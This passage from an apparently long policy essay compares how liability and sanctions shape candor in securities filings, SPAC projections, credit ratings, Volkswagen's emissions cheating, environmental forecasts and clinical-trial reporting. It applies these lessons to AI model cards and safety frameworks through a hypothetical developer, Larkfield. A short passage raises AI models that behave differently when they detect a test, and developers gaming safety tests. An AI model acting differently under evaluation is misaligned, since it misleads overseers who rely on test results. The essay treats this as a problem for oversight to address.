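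Page counts may be a poor measure of AI developers' candor, because a 200-page model card could come from a more open company or from one whose products have become harder to understand.

Schantl and Wagenhofer still describe the effect of litigation risk on disclosure as contentious. For AI safety statements, the class-action evidence deserves more weight because it comes from several separate legal changes, the drop in lawsuits is observable, and the lawsuits punished misleading statements, as California's ban is meant to do. However, it doesn't show that every kind of liability improves candor. Investors can sue a company for hiding bad news or inventing good news, and its managers can reduce both risks by disclosing early. Larkfield has no comparable way to limit its liability under California's law, which doesn't expressly require it to correct an old model card, and correcting one might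 even attract an investigation.

### What companies do after a lawsuit

Managers who have been sued may react differently from those who only fear a lawsuit. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, followed companies sued in 827 disclosure class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. After being sued, these companies were less likely to hold earnings calls or issue forecasts. The forecasts they did issue extended less far ahead, included numbers less often and gave wider ranges. These forecasts were as accurate as before, so the managers had apparently not become worse at forecasting.

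Rogers and Van Buskirk concluded that litigation encourages companies to avoid statements they might later be held accountable for. This is the best direct evidence for the chilling effect, and the effect appeared even though the companies had the 1995 safe harbor.

But investors usually sue after a share price collapses, when a company has other reasons to say little about its future. Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, accepted that disclosure had declined but questioned what the decline meant. After 654 lawsuits filed between 2001 and 2015 over earnings disclosures, managers issued fewer forecasts overall. They made fewer optimistic forecasts and made them later, but they warned of bad news, which investors most needed to hear, more often and sooner. Many managers who had never issued forecasts began to do so.

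If AI developers responded the same way, their model cards would contain fewer reassuring predictions and more warnings. Most readers would probably accept that change, though anyone who measured transparency by counting safety claims would see a decline.

### Longer warnings, written by lawyers

Companies can also respond to liability by changing how they write. American annual reports must list the main risks to the business, and many companies list nearly everything, from wars to bad weather. In February 2026, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, complained that these lists are "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". According to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026), he blamed companies' desire to qualify for safe harbors and defeat lawsuits alleging a failure to warn.

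Atkins proposed a shared list of risks common to all industries, and a new safe harbor for companies that don't describe the effects of a widely publicized event that also affects most other companies. Either change might shorten the documents, but experience suggests that lawyers won't quickly give up language that once seemed useful. The SEC tried to reduce general risk disclosures in 2020, but most companies kept their long lists, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

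An earlier study with the same title as Houston's, *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007), found a similar pattern in the warnings that companies attach to forecasts. Companies added warnings when their litigation risk rose but did not remove them when it fell. However, companies at greater risk updated their warnings more often and made them easier to read, perhaps because the safe harbor requires warnings to be "meaningful".

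Evidence on whole documents is less favorable to liability. *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures* (Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues, 2019) found that western companies' disclosures became significantly more readable, compared with those of companies elsewhere, after the 1999 ruling reduced their litigation risk. *Bogging Down Investors* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which studied the same ruling, also treats litigation risk as a cause of unreadable reports. However, the western companies also gave fewer warnings of bad news after the ruling.

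The lawyers who expect liability to make model cards vaguer are therefore partly right. Candor includes both writing clearly and disclosing unwelcome facts, and a legal change can improve one while damaging the other. Outside researchers would be better off if Larkfield reported the 58 on page 140 of a tedious card than if it published a readable two-page card that hid the number, though most customers would never read as far as page 140.

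### Forecasts that companies thought were safe

A special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, is a shell company that sells shares to the public, holds the money and then looks for a private business to merge with. It is a kind of blank-check company, because its first investors don't know what it will buy. The merger gives the private business a stock-market listing without a public offering of its own. Hundreds of SPACs raised money in 2020 and 2021.

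SPAC mergers resemble the gap in AI law more closely than any other case here. Companies had to publish documents and the SEC reviewed them, but many lawyers believed that nobody could successfully sue over the most important claims. Companies rarely publish financial projections in an ordinary initial public offering, because the 1995 law's safe harbor against lawsuits doesn't cover those offerings. Projections were common in SPAC mergers, according to JD Supra, a publisher of legal articles. The safe harbor also excludes blank-check companies, but the SEC's definition of that term covered only issuers of very cheap shares, so most SPACs fell outside it. An SEC official publicly questioned this reading of the law in April 2021.

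In *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) found that only about a third of the companies met or beat their revenue projections, whereas unbiased forecasters would have done so about half the time. Projections for more distant years were more exaggerated.

This fits the view that people exaggerate when they expect no sanction, but it isn't a clean test. Companies that chose SPACs were often young and unproven, and much of the boom took place in an overheated market where many sincere people made foolish predictions. The incentives were also unusually bad, because a SPAC's founders traditionally received a stake of about 20% that was worth little if they failed to complete a merger. Some of them might have published the same numbers without a safe harbor.

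Companies merging with SPACs disclosed more because they believed they were protected from liability. Investors in these mergers saw projections that investors in ordinary offerings never see, which is what supporters of safe harbors hope for, but the extra information was mostly too optimistic. A safe harbor for AI developers could have a similar result if it covered reassuring predictions as fully as admissions of danger.

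The safe harbor never covered false claims about completed tests. In 2021 the SEC charged Momentus, a space company about to merge with a SPAC, with telling investors that it had successfully tested its propulsion system in space. The system's only test in space had failed to achieve its main aims. Momentus agreed to pay $7 million without admitting wrongdoing. For an AI developer, the equivalent distinction would be between a reported result, such as "the model scored 31", and a prediction, such as "our safeguards will prevent misuse".

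In January 2024 the SEC adopted rules that removed the safe harbor from SPACs. The rules also require companies to disclose the main assumptions behind their projections. In certain cases, the private business merging with the SPAC shares responsibility for the registration statement (SEC press release, 2024). Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Relating to SPACs, Shell Companies and Projections* adds that companies must say who prepared a projection, why, and whether that person still believes it. An AI regulator could usefully ask the same about the risk estimates in a model card.

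The rules took effect in July 2024, after the boom had ended, so a simple comparison of projections before and after that date would be weak evidence of their effect. The SEC has since moved to relax other requirements. In May 2026 it proposed letting former SPACs use a short registration form sooner, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* (2026).

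### Credit ratings after 2010

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage-based investments that later collapsed. Investors who sued the agencies had little success, because courts tended to treat ratings as opinions protected as free speech.

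The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made it easier for investors to sue credit rating agencies. They had to show only that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. The act also removed ratings from the safe harbor for forecasts and gave the SEC more power to punish agencies. If liability had worked as intended, ratings should have become more accurate.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, studied corporate bonds from 2006 to 2012 and found that credit rating agencies gave lower ratings after the Act. Other things being equal, a bond's odds of being rated below investment grade were 19% higher. The odds of a false warning, defined as a low rating on a bond that didn't default within a year, were 84% higher.

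Before the Act, a downgrade reduced the price of a company's bonds by 1.02% on average, compared with 0.65% afterwards. The effect on share prices fell from 2.46% to 1.25%. Upgrades moved bond prices as much as before. Dimitrov and colleagues explain that an agency risks punishment if a company it rated highly defaults, but nobody sues over a low rating for a company that survives. Agencies therefore had a reason to lower ratings even when their own analysis didn't support it, and investors seem to have learned to take downgrades less seriously.

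Dodd-Frank exposed credit rating agencies to Section 11 liability if they allowed a company to include their ratings in a registration statement, so they refused permission. The market for new asset-backed securities froze because issuers had to include ratings. The SEC then suspended the requirement for those securities.

The study has no comparison group, because the Act applied to all the large agencies at once. It also covers a financial crisis and the recovery. Fewer companies defaulted during the recovery, so more low ratings would have counted as false warnings even if the agencies' methods had stayed the same. Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for economic conditions and found stronger effects in industries where Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced less competition and so had more reputation to protect. Both the controls and this pattern make changes in the economy a less likely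 explanation. The study did not cover the mortgage-based products that had prompted the law.

Other results differ. *The impact of the Dodd-Frank act on the informational content of ratings* found that ratings by Fitch, a smaller agency, also became less informative. But *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2022) found that the Act's effect depended on how complex the rated asset was, and reported some improvement in informativeness.

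An AI regulator could produce the same imbalance if it punished false reassurance and ignored false alarms. But a developer, unlike a rating agency, pays for its own false alarms. If Larkfield reported a score above 50 just to be safe, it would have to delay its release and add safeguards, which cost $100 million in the earlier example. An agency that lowers a rating may annoy a client, but the client pays the higher interest. Independent AI evaluators are more like the agencies, so strict liability might make them too pessimistic or drive them out of the business. Developers are more likely to make vague statements. They can't stay completely silent where the law requires a release report, whereas the rating agencies could refuse.

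### Reputation punishes some lies more than others

The formal penalty may matter less than the reaction of customers and investors. To estimate that reaction, researchers start with the drop in a company's market value when its misconduct becomes public, then subtract the expected fines and damages. If the company published false accounts, they also subtract the amount those accounts had added to its market value. They attribute the rest to lost reputation, meaning that customers leave or lenders charge more.

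In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) measured the losses of 585 companies that American authorities had pursued for false financial statements between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and reputational losses were more than 7.5 times as large. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar plus about three more when the truth came out, and $2.71 of the additional loss was lost reputation.

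The results were very different for pollution. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies also lost market value when they broke environmental laws, but the loss was about equal to their legal costs, so damage to their reputation added almost nothing. People who buy a company's paper or steel get the same product whether or not its factory has polluted a river.

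In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), Armour, Mayer and Polo studied companies punished by British financial authorities. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the size of the fines overall, but they occurred only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, not third parties. Britain is a good place to measure these losses because its authorities usually announced a case only after finishing it, so investors learned most of the news at once.

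These estimates are calculated by subtraction, so they include anything else that lowers a company's value, such as managers' lost time or the prospect of stricter regulation. But an error common to all cases would not explain why the estimates are large when companies cheat investors and close to zero when they pollute their neighbors.

An AI company's false claims about privacy or reliability harm its paying customers, who can leave, but a false claim about bioweapons mainly endangers other people. A hospital that uses Larkfield's model to summarize patient notes gets the same summaries whether or not the model could help someone make a virus. Some customers might conclude that a company that lied about one test would lie about others, and a catastrophe would frighten nearly everyone. Even so, the pollution results are a reason not to rely on the market to punish false statements about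 risks to the public.

The difference would greatly change the fine needed to deter Larkfield. In the earlier example, where reputation added nothing, the fine had to reach $450 million. If each dollar of fine came with $7.50 of lost reputation, about $53 million would be enough. These ratios are averages, and a legislator can't assume that a larger fine will bring a larger loss of reputation. But California, New York and Illinois have banned false statements about the very risks where reputation is probably the weakest deterrent, and their caps on fines would be low even if reputation provided most of the deterrence.

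A stock-market listing could partly make up for the lack of penalties for misleading safety statements. A hidden danger that might lead to lawsuits or force a company to withdraw its main product matters to shareholders as well as the public, and shareholders can sue. If a statement about bioweapons proved misleading, it could therefore cost a developer far more in a prospectus, such as Anthropic's, than in a model card on its website.

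## Declared against measured: car emissions, environmental forecasts and clinical trials

Most studies of company disclosure measure how much managers said, because it is hard to check how much of it was true. Carmakers, developers of large projects and sponsors of drug trials make statements to regulators, and outsiders have later compared these with the facts.

### How carmakers beat the European laboratory test

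Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, a national authority must certify that a prototype meets EU standards, a step called type approval. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019) reports that the authority accredits testing firms, which may work on the carmaker's premises, and that one country's approval is valid across the EU.

Until 2017 a car's official CO2 figure came from a test in which a professional driver took it through a fixed series of speeds on rollers. Reynaert and Sallee (2019) describe how much freedom this test allowed in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* Carmakers funded the test facilities, and no rule expressly stopped them from submitting a modified car. They removed optional equipment to save weight, took off the side mirrors, taped over the body seams and over-inflated the tires. American law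 was much more explicit about the condition of the test car.

At first the official figure mattered mainly to buyers. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average emissions of each carmaker's new cars, and it began enforcing the limit in 2012. No carmaker met the limit in 2007, and those that changed nothing would have paid an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several governments also began to tax cars by their official CO2 figures. A low figure was now worth far more to a carmaker, but authorities still checked it in the same way.

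Reynaert and Sallee compared official fuel consumption with fuel-card records from about 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands. The oldest models in the data used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the test. The gap changed little until the mid-2000s, then grew to almost 55% for models released in 2014. They calculated that about 65% of the improvement in test results since the new policies was false. Most of the drivers had company cars and may have driven them differently from private owners, but this could explain the trend only if the difference had grown every year.

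The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, found the same pattern in fuel-use records that drivers enter on a German website. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) report in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* that the gap grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to about 37% for those registered in 2016. The European Court of Auditors cites an earlier ICCT estimate that official emissions fell by almost 31% over those years, while emissions on the road fell by only 9%.

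A test can be inaccurate without anyone exploiting it, but ordinary error wouldn't start growing in the carmakers' favor just when the official figure began to determine what they paid. That pattern is much better evidence of bias than inaccuracy alone. Yet most of the methods were probably legal, and each figure was the genuine result of an approved test, so a ban on false statements would have done little. Larkfield would be in a similar position if its safety framework required only a test without web search and it truthfully reported the score of 31.

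Buyers may even have gained, because gaming the test cost carmakers less than meeting the limit honestly. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, the resulting lower prices were worth more to buyers than accurate fuel figures. The extra CO2 harmed everyone else, so customers had little reason to punish the companies, as with the polluting factories in the reputation studies. Reynaert and Sallee also found that the limit roughly tripled what a single carmaker could gain by gaming the test when all its rivals were honest.

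### Why American regulators caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's fraud went much further than taping over seams. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began work in 2006 on a diesel engine for the American market. When they realized they couldn't make it meet stricter emission limits and still appeal to enough customers, they wrote software that recognized the speeds of the official test. The car ran its full emission controls during a test but reduced them on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that includes a pollutant harmful to health.

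Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. The software was in 11 million vehicles worldwide, 8.5 million of them in Europe, according to *Type Approval Authorities’ EMIS hearings* (2016), a briefing by the campaign group Transport & Environment.

In March 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road tests, commissioned by the ICCT, showing far higher emissions than in the laboratory. Federal and Californian regulators then ran their own tests on the cars and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, its employees blamed innocent technical faults. They also presented a software update as a repair, though its purpose was to turn off the emission controls sooner when the car was not being tested.

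According to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) September 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted what it had done only when regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. The company faced an immediate loss of sales, which in the Larkfield model is a cost imposed at the review stage. Carmakers also have to return to the same reviewer every year.

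European officials had reason to be suspicious by 2011, when the European Commission's own research center reported that cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. EU law also banned test-cheating software, but national authorities were responsible for enforcing it, and the Commission could not fine a carmaker itself. *See, hear, speak no evil*, by the campaign group T&E, reports that the German, Italian, Dutch and Luxembourgish authorities gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, and that none of them had checked how cars performed outside the approval test. T&E was a critic of these authorities, but the powers the EU added after the scandal suggest that it had identified a real weakness.

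Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. It agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, on top of earlier settlements of $15.7 billion to deal with the cars and the pollution. Together these come to about $34,000 for each of the cars sold in the United States. Two employees went to prison in the United States. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018, though most of the cars were in Europe.

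American law already allowed fines of more than $30,000 per car when the engineers began, so the maximum total fine was far higher than California's $1 million cap for AI developers. It still didn't deter them, presumably because they thought nobody would find out.

### Road tests and on-board meters

After 2015 the EU changed several rules at once. It required new cars to pass a road test for nitrogen oxides and national authorities to test cars already in use. It gave the Commission the power to test cars, withdraw approvals and impose penalties. It also allowed independent groups to carry out official tests, though the European Court of Auditors warned that the cost might limit how many did.

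The road test significantly reduced nitrogen oxides from diesel cars, according to the auditors. At first the test allowed 168 milligrams per kilometer, about twice the laboratory limit of 80. The auditors also warned that carmakers might design cars to do well under the new test's conditions and pollute more outside them. Because the other reforms began around the same time, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the threat of penalties.

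The evidence on CO2 is clearer. From 2017 the EU gradually replaced the old laboratory test with a more realistic one, and the gap between official and on-road emissions recorded by German drivers fell from about 37% for 2016 cars to about 8% for 2018 cars. The ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024) uses a conversion factor of 1.21, meaning that a typical car's figure is 21% higher on the new test. A car that scored 100 on the old test and emitted 137 on the road would score 121 on the new one, so its gap would shrink from 37% to 13% without any change to the car. Most of the improvement apparently came from a better test rather than stricter punishment.

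Some of the rest may have come from a new form of gaming. The EU planned to base future limits partly on carmakers' first results in the new test, so carmakers briefly stood to gain from high figures. In 2018 the Commission's researchers found that carmakers' declared figures were on average about 4.5% higher than their own measurements. The errors had changed direction along with the incentive, so they are hard to explain as honest mistakes.

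Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines have had to carry meters that record how much fuel they use and how far they travel. The European Environment Agency's latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans. The meters show a larger gap than the German website, whose users are mostly private owners, but both sources show the gap growing again.

| Cars first registered in | Laboratory test | Source of road data | Road emissions above official figure |
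|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | Drivers' records | 4% |
| 2016 | Old | Drivers' records | About 37% |
| 2018 | New | Drivers' records | About 8% |
| 2021 | New | On-board meters | 18% |
| 2023 | New | On-board meters | 19% |
| 2021, plug-in hybrids | New | On-board meters | 265% |
| 2023, plug-in hybrids | New | On-board meters | 401% |

Plug-in hybrids, which can run on either fuel or a battery charged from the mains, have by far the largest gap between official and on-road emissions. T&E calculated in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* that those registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams of CO2 per kilometer on the road, compared with 24 in official tests. Ordinary combustion cars emitted 169. The gap exists mainly because the official calculation assumes that owners do a much larger share of their driving on electricity than they actually do. This assumption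 is part of the regulation, so carmakers can benefit from it without lying.

The EU planned to correct that assumption on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission announced it would postpone the change until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometers, saying carmakers needed short-term flexibility, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). Member states and the European Parliament can still object. The EU now has one of the best retrospective checks in any industry, with data from millions of cars, but the data don't change a carmaker's official figures until officials agree to use them.

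### Environmental forecasts that nobody could test

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before they approve a project likely to have significant effects, such as a dam or a mine. Other agencies and the public can comment on a draft. Opponents can ask a court to set aside the approval if the analysis is inadequate. The Act imposes no penalty if a forecast turns out to be wrong, and it doesn't generally require anyone to check.

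In 1987 Paul Culhane, a political scientist, published an audit of 239 forecasts from 29 American environmental impact statements. Few were clearly wrong, but only about 30% came close to the actual outcome without some qualification. Many of the others were so imprecise that a wide range of outcomes would have fit them. In Ronald Bisset's 1984 audit of four British developments, auditors could test only 77 of 791 predictions, and 57 of those were probably accurate. Some of the other predictions were too vague to test. For others, nobody had collected the right data, or the developer had changed the project after making the prediction.

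Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian environmental impact statements concentrated on the minority of predictions that were numerical and could be tested against later monitoring. He measured accuracy as the ratio between predicted and actual effects, so a perfect prediction scored 100%. The average was 44%, which means a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of more than two. Average accuracy was 33% when the effects proved worse than predicted and 53% when they were as predicted or milder.

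These errors went in both directions, unlike those in the car tests, so bias does not explain a good part of them. Ecosystems are hard to predict, and each project is different. The errors were larger when the harm exceeded the forecast, which might reflect bias, since the people who write these statements often work for the agency or company that wants the project. But this could also happen without bias, because a company that knows officials are monitoring its wastewater may keep pollution below the forecast, while accidents and design faults can push it far above. Buckley's sample also left out every prediction too vague to test, so it may understate bias, because a biased forecaster has good reason to be vague.

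The law may encourage this vagueness. A forecaster who expects a lawsuit before approval but no check afterwards gains by covering every subject and committing to few numbers. Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts similarly imprecise statements when nobody can verify them. But honest scientists who don't know the answer will also avoid giving a number, and the audits can't show which reason explains a vague forecast.

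Governments have since tightened the rules that apply after approval. Canada's 2012 assessment law required checks on whether forecasts were accurate, and made it an offence to break the conditions attached to an approval. A 2014 EU directive requires monitoring of significant harmful effects in projects that go ahead. The United States, by contrast, loosened review before approval in May 2025, when the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies over the content of their environmental impact statements. There is little evidence yet on whether any of these changes affected the accuracy of forecasts. Measuring that would take years of monitoring and, above all, forecasts specific enough to test.

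### Missing results from clinical trials

Drug companies can mislead people by publishing only the trials that went well. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published record on 12 antidepressants with the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared in a journal and 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive. Doctors who read the journals would have thought nearly every trial had succeeded.

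Before most trials of an experimental drug begin in the United States, the sponsor must submit its plan to the FDA and get approval from an ethics board. Under a 2007 law, the sponsor must also register most trials, other than the earliest safety studies, publicly on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must generally report the results there within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Sponsors can delay reporting in some cases, for example while a drug awaits its first approval. Detailed rules took effect in January 2017.

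The law allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for all violations handled in one proceeding. It also allows a fine of up to $10,000 a day, but only if the FDA sends a formal notice and the sponsor doesn't correct the violation within 30 days. Both amounts have since risen with inflation, and the daily fine can become large for a small sponsor. Federal agencies can also withhold research grants.

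In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre published a study of 4,209 trials whose results were due under the new rules. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of the trials and at some point for 64%. Compliance had not improved since July 2018, and the government had not fined anyone.

Industry sponsors had about three times the odds of reporting on time as universities, hospitals and other sponsors outside government. Sponsors with many trials had nearly 12 times the odds of those with few. Many universities may have missed the deadline because they lacked staff to file the results. If concealment were the main problem, companies might have done worst, since a bad result can ruin a product they hope to sell. But companies also depend on the FDA for future approvals, which gives them a stronger reason to follow its rules.

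Later figures are somewhat better. According to a public tracker run by Goldacre's group, sponsors had reported roughly three quarters of the trials that were due by the mid-2020s. That figure includes late reports, so it should be compared with the 64%, and part of the increase comes from sponsors reporting old trials late. In 2022 government auditors examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public sponsor of American medical research. Researchers had reported 35 on time, 12 late and 25 not at all. The NIH had continued to fund researchers who had not reported.

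The FDA sends a preliminary letter before a formal notice, and these letters seem to work. Reshma Ramachandran, Christopher Morten and Joseph Ross examined nearly 60 letters that the agency sent between 2013 and 2021. More than 90% of the sponsors then supplied the missing information, usually within weeks. The FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma. By 2024 it had sent only a handful and had not collected a fine.

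The FDA didn't choose the recipients at random, and there was no comparison group, so some might have reported anyway. But so many sponsors acted within weeks of receiving a letter, often after years without reporting, that coincidence seems unlikely. They already had the data, so reporting took little work, and they now knew the FDA had noticed. A fine that is never imposed can therefore have some effect if the authority looks for violations and threatens to impose it. But the FDA had sent fewer than ten letters a year on average, while well over a thousand trials in DeVito's study had no reported results.

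A sponsor that receives a letter will file a report, but the report may still be false. If Larkfield received a similar letter about a missing model card, it could easily publish a card that left out the score of 58.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI safety tests most resemble the old European car test. In both, the applicant prepares the product, pays for much of the testing and benefits from a good result. An AI developer that gives its testers little time, or leaves out tools that customers will have, is like a carmaker that removed the mirrors before a test. Larger fines for false statements would do little to prevent this unless the rules also specified the test conditions, as American rules did for cars.

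AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Volkswagen engineers had to write software to make cars do this and hide it for years, which left evidence for prosecutors. A model can learn to do the same in training without anyone at the company intending it. The developer could then sincerely make a statement that is badly wrong, and only observing the model in ordinary use would reveal the error.

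The comparison with cars is weakest in measurement. A car's CO2 emissions follow directly from the fuel it burns, so officials can compare a laboratory figure with data from millions of journeys in grams per kilometer. There is no agreed unit for how much a model helps someone make a virus. Few users ever try, and the result depends on their skill and how they phrase the questions. In this respect a model card is closer to an environmental forecast, and it could likewise contain few claims that anyone can prove wrong.

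Missing results are also harder to spot in AI testing, because developers don't generally register their tests in advance. ClinicalTrials.gov shows which registered trials have no results posted, so DeVito and colleagues could count them without access to anyone's files.

Comparing these industries can't isolate the effect of sanctions, because they differ in many other ways. Cars had a numerical limit with taxes attached, environmental statements had to survive lawsuits before approval, and trial sponsors had a deadline that anyone could check. Even within the car industry, Europe changed its tests and its penalties at about the same time. The direction of the errors is more useful evidence, because it doesn't depend on comparing industries. European carmakers' figures were consistently too low when low figures benefited them, and too high when high figures did. Researchers could look for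 the same pattern in AI developers' estimates.

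## How complete and accurate AI developers' safety documents are

Few researchers have yet compared AI developers' stated risks with later measurements, as others did for cars. Most have studied whether the documents cover a topic, whether their claims are specific enough to be proved false, and whether those claims are true. A good result on one of these is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Larkfield's statement that every test stayed below 50 covers an important topic and is specific, but it is false. If a card states only that a model may pose some biological risk, the claim is true but so vague that it is almost useless.

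### What the documents cover

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how many of 100 kinds of information they had disclosed about their leading model, from the size of its training data to how they enforce their rules of use. The average score was 37 in the first edition in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

The fall since 2024 may partly reflect changes to the researchers' questions. Of the 100 questions, nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the others became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a rough description of what its model could do, whereas in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Some of the decline was probably real, though. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.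 Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers approached filled in a report about themselves, compared with seven of 23 in 2025.

A company earns safety points in the index by naming the risks it considered, testing for them before release, publishing enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and saying which outsiders evaluated the model. The average company earned 32% of these points. Anthropic and OpenAI earned 60%, Google and Meta 20%, and xAI and Alibaba none. For safeguards built into the model, the average was 37%, and Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 80%.

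Overall scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and the image company Midjourney. All three are American and faced much the same lack of penalties in 2025, which could help explain the low average but not the gap between them. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses scored higher, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, all scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

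The index also contains a hint that liability can discourage disclosure. Companies said least about the properties of their training data, earning only 15% of the points there, and Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits are one reason. A developer that lists the books it copied gives the books' authors evidence against it. This liability for copying is separate from penalties for false statements.

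Part of a low score may reflect a lack of effort. When the researchers sent companies their provisional results, the companies' corrections and additions raised the average score by nearly ten points. Some of that information was presumably already on a website.

Smaller developers' model cards are uneven too. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published a study of 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Card writers filled in the training section most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked at the site's 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, all of which anyone can download and run. All but two had a card, and about three quarters had fields about safety.

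The more popular of these 500 models did not have more thorough safety documentation. Thoroughness depended much more on who had built the model. Documenting risks therefore doesn't seem to bring developers more downloads, and the new laws on frontier models won't apply to the many models below their computing thresholds.

Even the best model cards can omit how a company uses its own models before or instead of releasing them. A model that writes the company's code or generates training data for its successor could do damage even if it has no outside customers. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that California and the EU both require some reporting on internal use but don't specify what it should contain. They propose, for example, that developers state how long such models work without human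 direction and what share of the changes to their training systems a human expert reviews, both of which a report can currently leave out.

Counting topics can also mislead readers about the quality of the testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, includes a score for how completely a developer has reported them. It warns that developers may present a high score as proof of good testing, when it shows only that they filled in the form. Larkfield could score very well by reporting every detail of its January test, even though it ran that test without web search.

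### Promises that nobody can check

Many of the safety sections that Chae and colleagues read warned only in general terms, for example that a model "may generate harmful content". That warning applies to every released language model. It doesn't describe how anyone tested the model, what went wrong or how hard an attacker had to work, so no later discovery could contradict it.

Stelling and colleagues found similar problems in the safety frameworks of the largest developers. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework lost points both for ignoring a subject and for treating it vaguely. The scores measure what a company has written down, which may differ from what it does.

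Vague wording was often the problem. Companies said they "may consider" pausing development, or would take some step "as appropriate", without saying who would decide. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A framework that rules out "severe" risk has no clear meaning until someone defines "severe", and the company can do that after seeing the test results.

Stelling and colleagues accept that some of the low scores arise because the science is too young for precise promises, but this can't explain all of them. A company that copied the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. For risk analysis, the figures were 39% and 17%. Naming an executive who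 is responsible for risk requires no new science, yet the median score on that criterion was zero.

This vagueness fits both Crawford and Sobel's theory and the lawyers' prediction, and the scores can't tell us which reason weighed more.

### Promises that change without notice

A developer can also rewrite a promise that is inconveniently specific. This is often reasonable, because tests and models change quickly. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of this rewriting a reader would learn about from the developer's own explanation.

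Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and any changelog, announcement or marked-up copy that explained a revision. Seven of the developers had published more than one numbered version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, including new ones.

A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the developer, what the developer would publish, or what would follow from a test result. For example, it would be material if Larkfield changed "we will repeat the test after any major upgrade" to "we may repeat the test", but not if it corrected a spelling mistake.

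Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Let M be the number of material changes, S the number that the explanation doesn't mention at all, and P the number that it mentions only partly. A changelog might say, for instance, that a company had updated its safeguard requirements without saying that it had loosened them. The share of changes that stay silent is then

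strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

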